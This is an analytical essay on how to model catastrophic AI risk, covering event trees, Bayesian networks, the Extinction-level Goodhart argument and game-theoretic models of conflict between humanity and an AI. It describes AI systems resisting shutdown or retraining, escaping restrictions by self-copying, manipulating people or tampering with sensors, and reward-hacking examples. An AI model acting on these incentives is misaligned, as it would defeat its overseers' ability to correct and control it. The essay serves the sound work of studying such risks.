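# Sequences of Simple Models and Single Integrated Models in the Analysis of Catastrophic AI Risk

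## Two ways to build the argument, and what a model is for

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of a whole society or all of humanity. A central claim is that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could disempower humanity, leaving people without control over their future. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, divides this claim into three stages: AI systems might seek power, they might obtain it, and this could lead to catastrophe.

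Whether the claim is right depends on many things, including how well developers can shape a system's goals, how hard they are racing one another and how governments respond. A model reduces the number of things to consider. It is a simplified representation of part of the world, precise enough for a reader to work out what follows from its assumptions. A railway map, for example, is a model that keeps the order of the stations and leaves out the distances between them. People who model AI risk can build a sequence of simple models, each of which keeps a few features of the world, and read the results together, or they can build one integrated model that represents everything they think matters and how the parts are linked.

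### The same claim, modelled twice

A sequence of simple models might start with an AI system that can either cooperate with people or try to seize control. The system values seizing control at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and cooperation at some number *c* between 0 and 1. In the first model every attempt succeeds, so the system tries whenever *c* is below 1, meaning whenever people hold anything it wants. A critic objects that attempts can fail, so the second model gives an attempt a probability *p* of success. An attempt is then worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average, and the system tries only if *p* is greater than *c*. Another critic objects that people could bargain, so a third model lets them raise *c* by offering the system resources of its own. Anyone can check these steps on paper and see which objection changed the result. None of the three models includes rival developers,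 regulators or a second AI system.

Published simple models leave out just as much, and the better papers list what is missing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the race to artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a game between two players. It lists many features of a real race that this model omits. A real race unfolds as a series of moves, it may have more than two players, and each player is unsure how far ahead or behind it is. Within each country, a ruling party is also trying to stay in power. A country that lost the race might still build its own superintelligence, which would change both sides' choices and the probability that somebody loses control of the technology.

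The integrated approach puts such things into one diagram from the start. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) built a larger model around six propositions from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which together amount to an AI catastrophe. They added the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report had given, the spread of opinion among those reviewers, and "outside view" arguments, which reason from comparable cases instead of from a mechanism. The result has roughly 150 objects. A user sets the inputs with sliders, weights each source of opinion, and reads off a probability of catastrophe. The model still covers only what its builders thought mattered. Participants in a later workshop on the model, whose views appear in the comments on the paper, pointed out that it omits catastrophes in which rapid social change causes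 the harm and no AI system seeks power.

### The parts of a model

A factor is a feature of the world that a model represents, such as what cooperation is worth to the AI system in the bargaining example. A parameter is a number that the model takes as input, such as *p* or *c*. A model's structure is which factors it contains and how they connect. The rule "attempt if *p* is greater than *c*" is part of the structure because it stays the same when the values of *p* and *c* change. Two people who accept this rule may still disagree about *p*. But if they disagree about the rule itself, perhaps because one doubts that the AI system will weigh outcomes this way, a better estimate of *p* will not settle the disagreement.

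Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the state of the other. With illustrative numbers, raising *c* from 0.3 to 0.5 stops a system whose chance of success is 0.4 but makes no difference to one whose chance is 0.9. How much bargaining helps therefore depends on how strong the system is.

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The parameter *p*, the probability that the system gains control *given that it tries*, is an example. An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later success or failure. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path once the starting event has happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of event trees to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of nuclear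 power for the US government. A tree for AI might start when developers deploy a misaligned system, then branch at whether it tries to gain control, whether it gets past the safeguards and whether people fail to recover. With illustrative probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, each conditional on the branches before it, the worst path has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, given deployment.

A Bayesian network drops the requirement that events follow a single line. It is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with a table giving each factor's probability for every state of the factors that point to it. An arrow might run from "developers are racing" to "safeguards are weak", with a table that gives weak safeguards a probability of 60% in a race and 20% otherwise (illustrative figures again). A second arrow from the same race to "developers deploy a misaligned system" would show that the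 two share a cause. As Jackson and colleagues explain, analysts can also use the network to update their estimates when new evidence arrives, such as tests of an AI system's abilities. However, the network needs a large number of table entries, and no data exist for many of them.

Experts often have to fill them, through a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities called expert elicitation. The reviewers' figures in Martin and colleagues' model came from such an exercise, in which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked AI safety researchers to put their own numbers on Carlsmith's propositions. The answers varied widely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes it as common in this field for one expert to give 15% where another gives 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two weather forecasters.

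When inputs are this uncertain, analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges and look at the spread of results. For the bargaining model, one could draw *p* evenly from between 0 and 1, and *c* evenly from between 0 and 0.5. Over many draws, *p* exceeds *c* about three-quarters of the time, though this result is only illustrative because the ranges are.

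### Three jobs for a risk model

The three-quarters figure follows entirely from two ranges that nobody measured, so it is not the probability of an attempted takeover, though it looks like one. The bargaining model is useful for showing that an outcome is possible and by what mechanism. People also use risk models to estimate how probable the outcome is and to rank the measures that might prevent it.

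*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question (2026)* is a recent example of work on mechanism. In its model, human authorities choose whether to trust or pre-empt an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and the AGI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. The game can have two Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Both sides attack in one, and neither attacks in the other. But if the AGI's net gain from fighting is positive, it fights, and peace is no longer an equilibrium. The argument assumes that both sides are rational and that each knows the other's incentives. Readers can see how conflict arises and which assumptions they might dispute. However, the payoffs are ranked only as better or worse, and the game provides no evidence about how likely a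 real AGI is to have a positive net gain from fighting.

Jackson and colleagues separate scenario building, which maps the causal path from a hazard to a harm, from risk estimation, which puts numbers on the likelihood and severity of that path, and they recommend doing both. They find that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for choosing between safety measures or setting limits on acceptable risk. The earlier paper *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) makes a similar distinction. It describes a diagram of pathways as useful before anyone has numbers for it, because the diagram can show what might happen, where the main uncertainties lie, which early events to watch for and what sorts of intervention could help. With numbers, the diagram can also support forecasts and formal decision analysis.

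A good estimate of the probability of catastrophe does not automatically yield a good ranking of measures to prevent it. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the risk at 5%. Better computer security could remove that risk if all of it comes from criminals stealing an AI system, but would do nothing if all of it comes from the developer's own deployment of the system. The estimate is the same in both cases, so officials deciding how to spend a single budget would learn very little from it.

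The reverse also happens. An analyst can sometimes rank two measures without knowing the overall probability, which qualifies the view that unquantified models are hard to use for setting priorities. If a catastrophe requires three steps, its probability is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃, each conditional on the ones before. Halving *p*₁ without changing the other two halves the total, whatever their values. That reduces the risk more than cutting *p*₂ by a tenth, whether the total risk is 1% or 40%. The ranking depends on the structure being right and on knowing roughly what each measure does to its own step. It also doesn't show whether either measure is worthwhile, since halving a 40% risk justifies far more sacrifice than halving a 1% risk.

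A model with 150 objects can include estimates and considerations that the confrontation game ignores, which helps in estimating a probability. It is a poor tool for explaining a mechanism to a sceptic, who cannot easily tell which of the many links produced the answer. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, calls for models of AI threats that clarify both the magnitude of a risk and the details of what it would look like. It is reasonable to want both from a body of research, but that is a lot to want from any single model.

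### The modelling dialogue

The bargaining example developed through a modelling dialogue, in which one side offers a simple model and the other names a factor that the model omits and that might change its conclusion. The next model adds only that factor. Sometimes the conclusion fails, and sometimes it holds and the critic has to find another objection. Often it holds for some parameter values but not others, which is probably the most useful result because it turns a general disagreement into a question about a quantity. The objection about bargaining becomes the question of whether people can credibly offer an AI system more than its chance of seizing control is worth to it.

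"Modelling dialogue" does not appear to be the established name of any method, and the procedure has no obvious inventor, but philosophers of science have described something close to it. In *Argumentative Landscapes*, Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020) studied models in social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things. They hold that one should judge such a model as a device within an argument, considering the dispute it belongs to and the whole family of related models. Aydinonat (2024) sketched a similar account for economics in *Economic models as argumentative devices*, and *Economic Models in the Wild* (2026) examines how models function in arguments over policy. On this view, leaving out a factor is not a serious flaw in a model if the next model in the family includes it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that an inaccurate model can still test a particular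 argument, as long as it captures what the argument depends on.

Policy modellers have tried a version of this with real participants. *Models as ‘interested amateurs’* (2017) reports on two projects whose organisers wanted simple, accessible models to structure a discussion and raise questions that an expert might think too stupid to ask, rather than to produce forecasts. In one project, about a river, participants sorted the gaps in their knowledge into those they could fill by talking to other interested parties and those that needed new research on the river's processes. The author concluded that the value lay mostly in the process, and he looked forward to building more models for policy people to attack.

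The bargaining model shows a weakness in this procedure. With illustrative values of *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5, the AI system cooperates. One critic points out that the system could copy itself to other computers, which raises *p* to 0.45. Another critic, starting again from the original model, points out that the developer plans to replace the system soon, which lowers *c* to 0.35. The system still cooperates in each case, but if both changes are made to the same model, *p* exceeds *c* and the system tries to seize control. Analysts would miss this combined effect if they removed each factor before adding the next, which is the best reason for wanting an integrated model. Keeping the earlier factors would solve the problem, but the models would become more complex with each round.

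### Cowen's challenge and the first replies

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's podcast, that after some 20 years of serious discussion of AI and existential risk ("X-risk", a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future), "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, transcribes the key passages. Cowen compared AI with COVID and climate change, which he said have models that anyone can inspect and like or dislike, and that are then tested against data. According to the episode description, which he posted on his blog in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he argued that the people most worried about AI need to make a more convincing case.

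Virissimo, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, compared this with a request from the philosopher David Chalmers for a canonical statement of the argument with premises and a conclusion. He argued that intellectual communities specialise in analysing particular types of argument, and asked whether anyone was recasting the case for AI risk to suit them. One participant listed existing quantitative work on when advanced AI might arrive and how fast it might transform the economy. Another objected that those models leave out the step in which the AI kills anyone. Someone replied that this step had been modelled too, both in simple games where a system with advanced technology and misaligned goals does best by removing people, and in arguments with numbered premises, such as Carlsmith's. Virissimo agreed that one could give Carlsmith's report to a philosopher and ask which premise they deny,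 then asked whether anything similar existed for economists.

Commenters on the forum post were less confident that Cowen would be satisfied. One offered Carlsmith's argument as a model but doubted that Cowen would like it, since it is not very complicated and requires every one of its steps to hold. Another had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first and then falls rapidly once AI systems become better at deception than people are at oversight. The commenter said Cowen had seen it and agreed that it was cool, but not actual evidence. A third rejected the whole exercise, arguing that mathematical modelling would be "pretense of knowledge" when so much is unknown about where the technology leads.

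A comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* offered a more careful defence. The commenter noted that COVID modelling combined a simple mathematical model of infection with much looser reasoning about how the public would respond. Nobody has a mathematical model of whether a particular government will build nuclear weapons, and analysts use war games and expert judgement for such questions. On this view, a fair standard for AI would be explicit models for the technical questions and other methods for the political ones. The reply was that Cowen probably wanted an account of the incentives of AI companies, regulators and the AI systems themselves, and that economists do not regard a survey of experts as a model.

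Taken literally, Cowen's claim was false. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* had appeared seven years earlier, with a formal structure covering both the human process of building an AI and features of the AI itself. But Cowen had asked for assumptions open to inspection and tests against data, and the replies mostly supplied the first. Premises and simple games do make assumptions explicit, and by that standard the field had more to show than he allowed. None of the replies offered the kind of test against data that COVID models faced. Economists have since taken up some of the modeling themselves. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, Growiec describes a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner on existential risk and economic growth. His title suggests that getting such work published has also been an obstacle.

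## Deciding what a model must contain

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Vojta Kovarik, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson offer a method for deciding what a model can safely leave out. For each premise of an argument, they list what a model must represent to test that premise. A model that lacks anything on the list is no use for testing the argument, however realistic it is otherwise.

### A rocket aimed at the Moon

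An invented conversation introduces the method. Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, and his argument has three premises: the rocket is pointing straight at the Moon now, the Moon will move from its position at launch, and the rocket is too slow to get there before the Moon moves. They agree to settle the matter with a formal model and must then choose one.

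A model that predicts what the rocket will actually do might need mathematics that neither of them understands, or that nobody has invented yet. A model that only tests Bob's argument needs to represent the direction of the rocket and of the Moon, let the Moon change position, and track how long the rocket takes to reach the Moon's starting point. A flat picture in which the Moon slides along a straight line, with no gravity or air, is enough for this.

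The flat picture is wrong about nearly everything, but its errors are too small to change the answer. The Moon moves about one kilometre a second and is about 3,500 kilometres wide, so a rocket aimed at its centre has about half an hour to get there before the Moon moves out of the way. The Apollo missions took about three days. Adding gravity would change the travel time, but not by enough to help Alice.

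This calculation uses the Moon's diameter, which is not among the three requirements. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a model can meet all three and still fail to settle the argument because it omits the diameter. Their method can rule out bad models but cannot guarantee that a model is good. It also tests only the argument, so even if Bob is wrong about the Moon, the rocket might still explode on the way.

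### The argument about extinction

Kovarik and colleagues focus on a hypothesis called Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, and take no position on whether it is true. Goodhart's law is a saying from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The extinction-level version holds that almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kovarik's companion series of forum posts, notes that because the hypothesis is about what happens under extreme optimisation, someone can accept it and still be sceptical about AI risk if they expect no real system to optimise that hard.

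The argument for the law has four premises:

- A1: People's attempts to specify their values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
- A2: An imperfect goal gives an AI an incentive to disrupt its environment, because it can modify almost anything or dismantle it for resources.
- A3: Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their surroundings. People would also object to the disruption, which gives the AI a reason to get rid of them first.
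- A4: Restrictions on the AI's actions will fail if it is powerful enough, because the real world offers many ways round them.

The paper considers four such ways and illustrates them with a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle on the floor and tell it to stay inside. The robot could act through others, for example by persuading a person to follow its instructions (A4.1). It could build a helper or upload a copy of its code to a nearby computer, since the order covered only the robot (A4.2). It could attack the restriction by rubbing out the chalk, or by damaging its cameras so it can't see the line (A4.3). Or it could do something its owners never foresaw, such as discovering a way to manipulate the human mind that makes them withdraw the order (A4.4). The argument requires A1, A2, A3 and at least one of A4.1 to A4.4 to hold.

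Each premise gives rise to a necessary condition (NC) on the environment, meaning the simulated or imagined world in which the AI acts.

| Condition | What the environment must have | An environment that fails |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, from A1 | Things people care about, made out of simpler parts instead of supplied ready-made | A game where the AI's two actions carry the labels "help" and "harm" |
| NC2, from A2 | Parts that the AI can change or dismantle, almost without exception | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
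| NC3, from A3 | Outcomes that stand for human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant part of the universe without humans |
| NC4, from A4 | At least one of the four features below | A model of the Earth inside the video game Minecraft |
| NC4.1 | Other agents or powerful processes that react flexibly to the AI | The Sims, a video game whose characters are too inflexible |
| NC4.2 | A way for the AI to copy itself | Core War, a contest between computer programs, with copying banned |
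| NC4.3 | Restrictions that exist entirely inside the environment | Thought experiments that place the AI's goal outside the universe |
| NC4.4 | Workings that the AI's designer does not know about | Idealised simulations whose designers regard exploiting a bug as illegitimate |

A further condition, NC0, requires the modeller to have at least tried to be accurate. Chess meets it as a model of two people playing chess, but not as a model of war between two medieval kingdoms. Without NC0, a modeller could satisfy NC3 by writing "extinction" on one square of a board game.

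Kovarik and colleagues get these conditions by inspecting the premises, and some of them seem stricter than necessary. An environment with a fair number of indestructible objects could probably still show whether an AI has reason to dismantle the rest. But the list is useful for catching the common mistake of building a model for one purpose and then drawing conclusions from it about something it cannot represent.

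### Informative or solvable

If the aim is a proof, the environment must also be solvable, meaning that for any goal someone might give the AI, an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a near-optimal strategy and prove it is near-optimal. Toy problems and some variants of poker meet this requirement, but the real world and a simulation of it that runs on Newtonian physics do not. This requirement matters less than the others, because researchers can still run experiments in an environment they cannot solve.

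Each of the other conditions makes an environment harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues give examples to show that the conditions are independent, but none of the examples is solvable. They suggest that a model rich enough to be informative about extinction may be too complex for rigorous proof. Experiments might require building ever more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if the danger is real. They conclude that existing scientific methods might therefore be unable to show whether AI poses a risk of human extinction.

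This is a conjecture, and the length of the list does little to support it. Bob's argument also generated a list of conditions, yet a single division settled it. The AI case is harder mainly because NC1 conflicts with proof. To prove that a strategy ends in extinction, the modeller has to define exactly which states count as extinction. The designer can then give the AI that definition with a large penalty attached, which removes that particular flaw from the goal. For example, if one square on a grid is a button that kills everyone, it is easy to prove that a careless goal could lead the AI to press it, and just as easy to forbid the square. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* proposes more generally that, with some caveats, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is false in any environment simple enough for formal analysis.

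A grid leaves out much of what Kovarik's more detailed account of the dynamics behind AI risk describes. Human concepts are many levels of abstraction away from physics, and an AI's inputs and outputs match neither. Nobody knows the correct language for fundamental physics, and people do not fully know their own preferences. A simulated robot that receives pixels and controls its joints faces part of this problem, while an AI that reads the contents of each square and chooses "up" or "down" faces almost none of it. Kovarik ran into the resulting dilemma while working on alignment proposals. In the models he could analyse, a proposal would work, but so would reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method that is easier to use. These models did not contain the problem that the proposal was supposed to solve. The richer models he imagined, in which the problem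 would arise, were too complicated to analyse.

The same tension appears in a more recent attempt to define catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare an AI's performance with two reference values. The baseline value is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value is what the designer gets from a very simple course of events that has no connection with anyone's preferences, such as a world that is rearranged at random at every step. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

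*V* ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

At η = 1, the AI has undone everything that made the world better than one unconnected to human wishes.

Their first example is a grid with one good location and one bad one, both unknown in advance. With 48 squares on each side and their chosen parameters, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is exactly 0. They concede that a designer might not regard any path across a grid as a catastrophe, so they turn to a Minecraft city that a player has spent a long time building, where the loss would be obvious. They do not calculate the two values for this world, which has a billion cells and 440 types of block. Instead, they argue informally that a Python program needs only 12 symbols to describe a completely random world, and that 12 symbols are very unlikely to be enough to describe a good building. This argument is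 plausible but, unlike their result for the grid, it is not a proof.

### Testing the premises one at a time

Kovarik and colleagues allow that people might avoid the dilemma by splitting the question into independent sub-problems and studying each with a manageable model. Each condition comes from one premise, so only a model of the whole argument has to meet all of them. A model that tests only whether an AI can escape a restriction by copying itself needs a restriction and a way to copy, but it doesn't need realistic human values.

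This is enough to refute the argument. A1, A2 and A3 must all hold, so a good model that refutes one of them defeats the argument, although the law could still be true for some other reason. A4 has four alternative routes, so one that works establishes the premise, and a model that blocks one leaves three open. Supporting the whole argument is harder, because each premise could hold in its own model without all of them holding in the same world.

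Researchers can study what happens when someone optimises an imperfect measure of a goal without modelling people who could go extinct. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the result depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose an AI picks the highest-scoring of many plans. If very large errors are extremely rare, a very high score is still some evidence of the plan's quality. If they are more common, the winning plan's score is probably mostly error. Long tails therefore make it more likely that optimising the measure damages the goal. Simple models of this kind often assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful because measures tend to fail in particular circumstances. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, formalise the problem without assuming independence.

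A2 and A3 are harder to test separately. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) isolates a stronger claim that lies between them, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain values to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. The paper explains why sceptics of this claim remain unconvinced by arguments from misalignment. In one of its examples, an agent tasked with minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. These cases show that an agent's goals can go wrong, but they provide little evidence of how far an agent would go in pursuing them.

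Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that in one model an AI with a badly specified goal gains only from the first 5% of the world's resources, and in another humanity dies out if it loses 60%. The models support both premises, that the AI has an incentive to disrupt the environment and that extreme disruption is fatal, but humanity survives because the AI gains nothing by taking more than 5%. Kovarik and colleagues would probably dispute the 5%. They suggest that even an AI that had hacked its own reward signal might want to survive for a long time or run many fast copies of itself, and might transform the Earth to do so. They may be right, but their objection is about how much the AI would take, and that amount has to be an output of the incentives model and an input to the survival model.

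Other premises interact too. An AI that gets around its restrictions by working through people (A4.1) needs those people alive for as long as it depends on them, so this route supports A4 but weakens A3, at least for a time. A1 bears on A4 because people also have to specify the restrictions, and they may leave loopholes in them as they do in goals. A model that assumed the designer could write a flawless restriction would leave out part of the problem.

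A sequence of simple models can handle these links if each model's result is an input to the next. This avoids the dilemma as long as the models need to share only a few quantities. If nearly every premise affects every other, the analyst ends up with an integrated model and correspondingly more parameters.

### A solvable model of catastrophe

The most direct challenge to Kovarik's conjecture is a single simple model. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a result close to Extinction-level Goodhart's Law for objectives based on outcomes. They avoid the problem of the forbidden square by limiting how much the designer can tell the AI. The modeller can say which outcomes are safe, but the designer has to convey this to the AI in a message with a limited number of bits.

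Their simplest case has an endless list of possible outcomes. Each is safe with probability *s*, and the AI is able to bring it about with probability *a*, independently of all the others. The designer ranks the outcomes without knowing which ones the AI can bring about. The AI does know, and it chooses the highest-ranked outcome within its reach. For the result to be reliably safe, the ranking needs safe outcomes near the top whichever ones turn out to be possible, which means a contingency list of roughly 1/*a* safe outcomes. If the designer wants a safe result with probability at least *t*, the ranking must contain at least

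(1/*a*) × *D*(*t*, *s*)

bits of information about what the designer values. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another.

The formula shows how much the conclusion depends on *a*. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* = 0.001 and *t* = 0.5, which makes *D* about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small file. If *a* is one in a million billion, the minimum is 500 terabytes. The theorem holds in both cases, but Marklund and colleagues have in mind something closer to the larger figure, or well beyond it. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These are rough guesses, and how alarming the result is depends on how accurate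 they are.

The assumption of independence is the model's main weakness, because it prevents the AI from learning anything about similar outcomes when it learns that one outcome is terrible. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the proof to clusters of outcomes, with perfect generalisation within each cluster and none between clusters. They argue that the information requirement would still be enormous, but they assume that the outcomes in a cluster are all within the AI's reach or all out of it. If a cluster contained many outcomes that were possible in different circumstances, the designer would need a much shorter list. The theorem also does not cover AI systems trained on direct evaluations of their actions, for example of how well they imitate people.

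The model fails most of the conditions in the table. It contains nothing to dismantle, no people and no restrictions. It replaces A2 and A3 with the assumption that an AI optimising an arbitrary goal does far worse than an AI behaving at random. Marklund and colleagues explain that a robot with random controls falls over, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal rearranges the world. Given this assumption, the model shows how a badly specified goal leads to catastrophe, but another model would have to justify the assumption. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, a designer who can send only a short message can still get better results than random behaviour would, provided the AI optimises weakly enough.

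Whether this refutes Kovarik's conjecture depends on NC0. Anyone who accepts independent outcomes as a rough but serious picture of the world has a solvable model in which nearly every outcome-based goal leads to catastrophe, but those who regard them as a mathematical convenience can say that the modellers built the catastrophe into the model.

### What the absence of a proof shows

Kovarik considers these ideas most useful for advocacy. According to *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, quite a few people are sceptical of AI risk because nobody has described the threat rigorously. If even a real threat would be very hard to describe that way, the lack of a rigorous description should not reassure people much. The series also suggests that computer science and machine learning may have a blind spot here.

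This is correct as a point about evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the probability of a real risk at 20% and believes that nobody could prove the risk if it were not real. If a real risk had only a 5% chance of producing a rigorous proof by now, the lack of one should lower their estimate to about 19%. If it had a 60% chance, the estimate should fall to about 9%. The disagreement is over how likely a proof would be if the risk were real, and the complexity argument is a reason to favour the lower figure of 5%. It would also weaken part of Cowen's complaint about missing models.

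However, the same reasoning makes the hypothesis harder to test. If its supporters do not expect a proof and think a decisive experiment would be too dangerous, it is not obvious what could count against the hypothesis. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for not supplying the evidence that its title calls for. They are criticising a confident prediction of doom, which Kovarik and his co-authors do not make. But the complaint applies to more than one book. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented discussion with bold and often unsubstantiated claims.

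The critics are right that the complexity argument does not strengthen the case for AI risk. It explains why a proof would be missing if the risk were real, but a proof would also be missing if the risk were imaginary. The objection is weaker against the separate premises, some of which people can test without risking extinction. Anyone who believes A4.3, for example, should expect AI systems to start tampering with their restrictions in controlled tests well before they are powerful enough to kill everyone. If increasingly capable systems had the opportunity and never did so, that would be evidence against the premise. Researchers could run such tests in environments far too complex to solve, because only proofs require solvable ones.

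## Building a sequence of simple models, one objection at a time

Someone who has divided an argument into parts still has to decide which part to model first, what to add next and when to stop. Anyone who makes these decisions along the way can steer a sequence of models towards almost any conclusion, so the two sides in a modelling dialogue should agree on a procedure before they start. Six steps are enough:

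1. State the claim precisely enough for a model to contradict it.
2. Build the smallest model that yields the claim.
3. Ask a critic for the omitted factor most likely to overturn the result.
4. Build the next model around that factor, and say which earlier factors it keeps.
5. Record whether the verdict changed and which assumptions the new verdict needs.
6. Stop according to a rule chosen before the first model.

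The second step is less generous to the person making the claim than it may seem, because a small model lets a critic see how few assumptions support the claim. The stopping rule should not depend on who is winning. For example, the two sides might agree to stop once two new models in a row have left the verdict unchanged, or after ten models, whichever comes first.

The procedure is easiest to follow in a real dispute, such as whether an AI system with its own goals and power comparable to humanity's would end up in violent conflict with people. Several published models bear on this question, and most of them answer an objection to one of the others, although nobody wrote them as a dialogue.

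### A game in which both sides attack

The smallest model comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). It covers AI systems that have goals that conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are at least moderately powerful. Under present law, such a system would be the property of the company that built it. If the system's goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, the company would gain by replacing it with a system whose goals overlapped by 80%. The company therefore has a reason to switch the system off or retrain it. The system has a reason to resist, because either would stop it from achieving its goals. If it resisted, the government might step in on the company's side.

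The model reduces this to a game between humanity and one AI. Each side chooses once, at the same time as the other, whether to attack or to leave the other alone. Switching the AI off counts as an attack. The payoffs are illustrative, with humanity's first in each pair:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

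If the AI attacks, humanity gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If the AI holds back, humanity gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humanity in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a best choice regardless of what the other does, but those choices leave both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise.

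One objection is that people could threaten to punish the AI for attacking. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has little left to lose. Another objection is that people could promise the AI some protection, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. But people can't credibly promise to keep honouring that right as AI becomes more capable. The right is also roughly zero-sum, so whatever it gives the AI comes from humanity.

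Suppose the protection transfers some amount from humanity to the AI as long as neither side attacks. The transfer must be at least 2,000 for the AI to stop preferring a surprise attack. That leaves humanity with at most 1,000 from peace, compared with 5,000 from a surprise attack of its own. No transfer satisfies both sides, because peace produces only 6,000 in total, and giving each side as much as it would get from a surprise attack would take 10,000.

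With different payoffs, a transfer can work. If a surprise attack were worth only 3,500 to the AI and 2,000 to humanity, any transfer between 500 and 1,000 would give each side a reason to keep the peace if it expected the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein accept that the result is sensitive to payoffs that nobody knows. That is a good reason not to rely on protections alone, but it is also a reason to doubt the dilemma itself, which depends on the same payoffs.

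### Room for a deal

The game offers only two options, but most real conflicts end in some kind of settlement. Goldstein raises this objection himself in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* War kills people and destroys infrastructure, so each side could do better by agreeing to roughly what it would have won by fighting, without the destruction. He develops the point using the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war.

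In this model, the two sides divide a pot of resources of size 1. If they fight, the war destroys a proportion *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If the AI wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity. In Goldstein's example, each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, which makes war worth 0.4 to each. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pot is better for both sides than fighting.

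In general, the AI's share can be anything from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). (The paper prints a different upper limit, which appears to be a slip.) This range has width *d*, so there is more room for a deal when war would be more destructive. An imbalance of power shifts the range but doesn't narrow it. If the AI's chance of winning were 90%, its share would be between 0.72 and 0.92. Humanity would get a poor settlement, but both sides would still prefer it to war.

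The conclusion has changed from certain conflict to peace because the new model assumes that both sides agree on the value of *p* and that both keep any deal they make. The first model needed neither assumption, and Goldstein argues that each is especially doubtful when one side is an AI.

### Disagreement about who would win

Each side bases its demand on its own estimate of its chances of winning. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the pot, the AI puts its chance of winning at 70%, and humans put the AI's chance at 40%. The AI will not accept less than 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot, and humans will not accept less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These demands add up to more than 1, so there is no deal that both prefer to war.

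Goldstein gives many reasons to expect poor estimates. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to its chances in a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from, and biological weapons, for example, might have no effect on an AI. Researchers also have little insight into how AI systems form plans, and those systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations.

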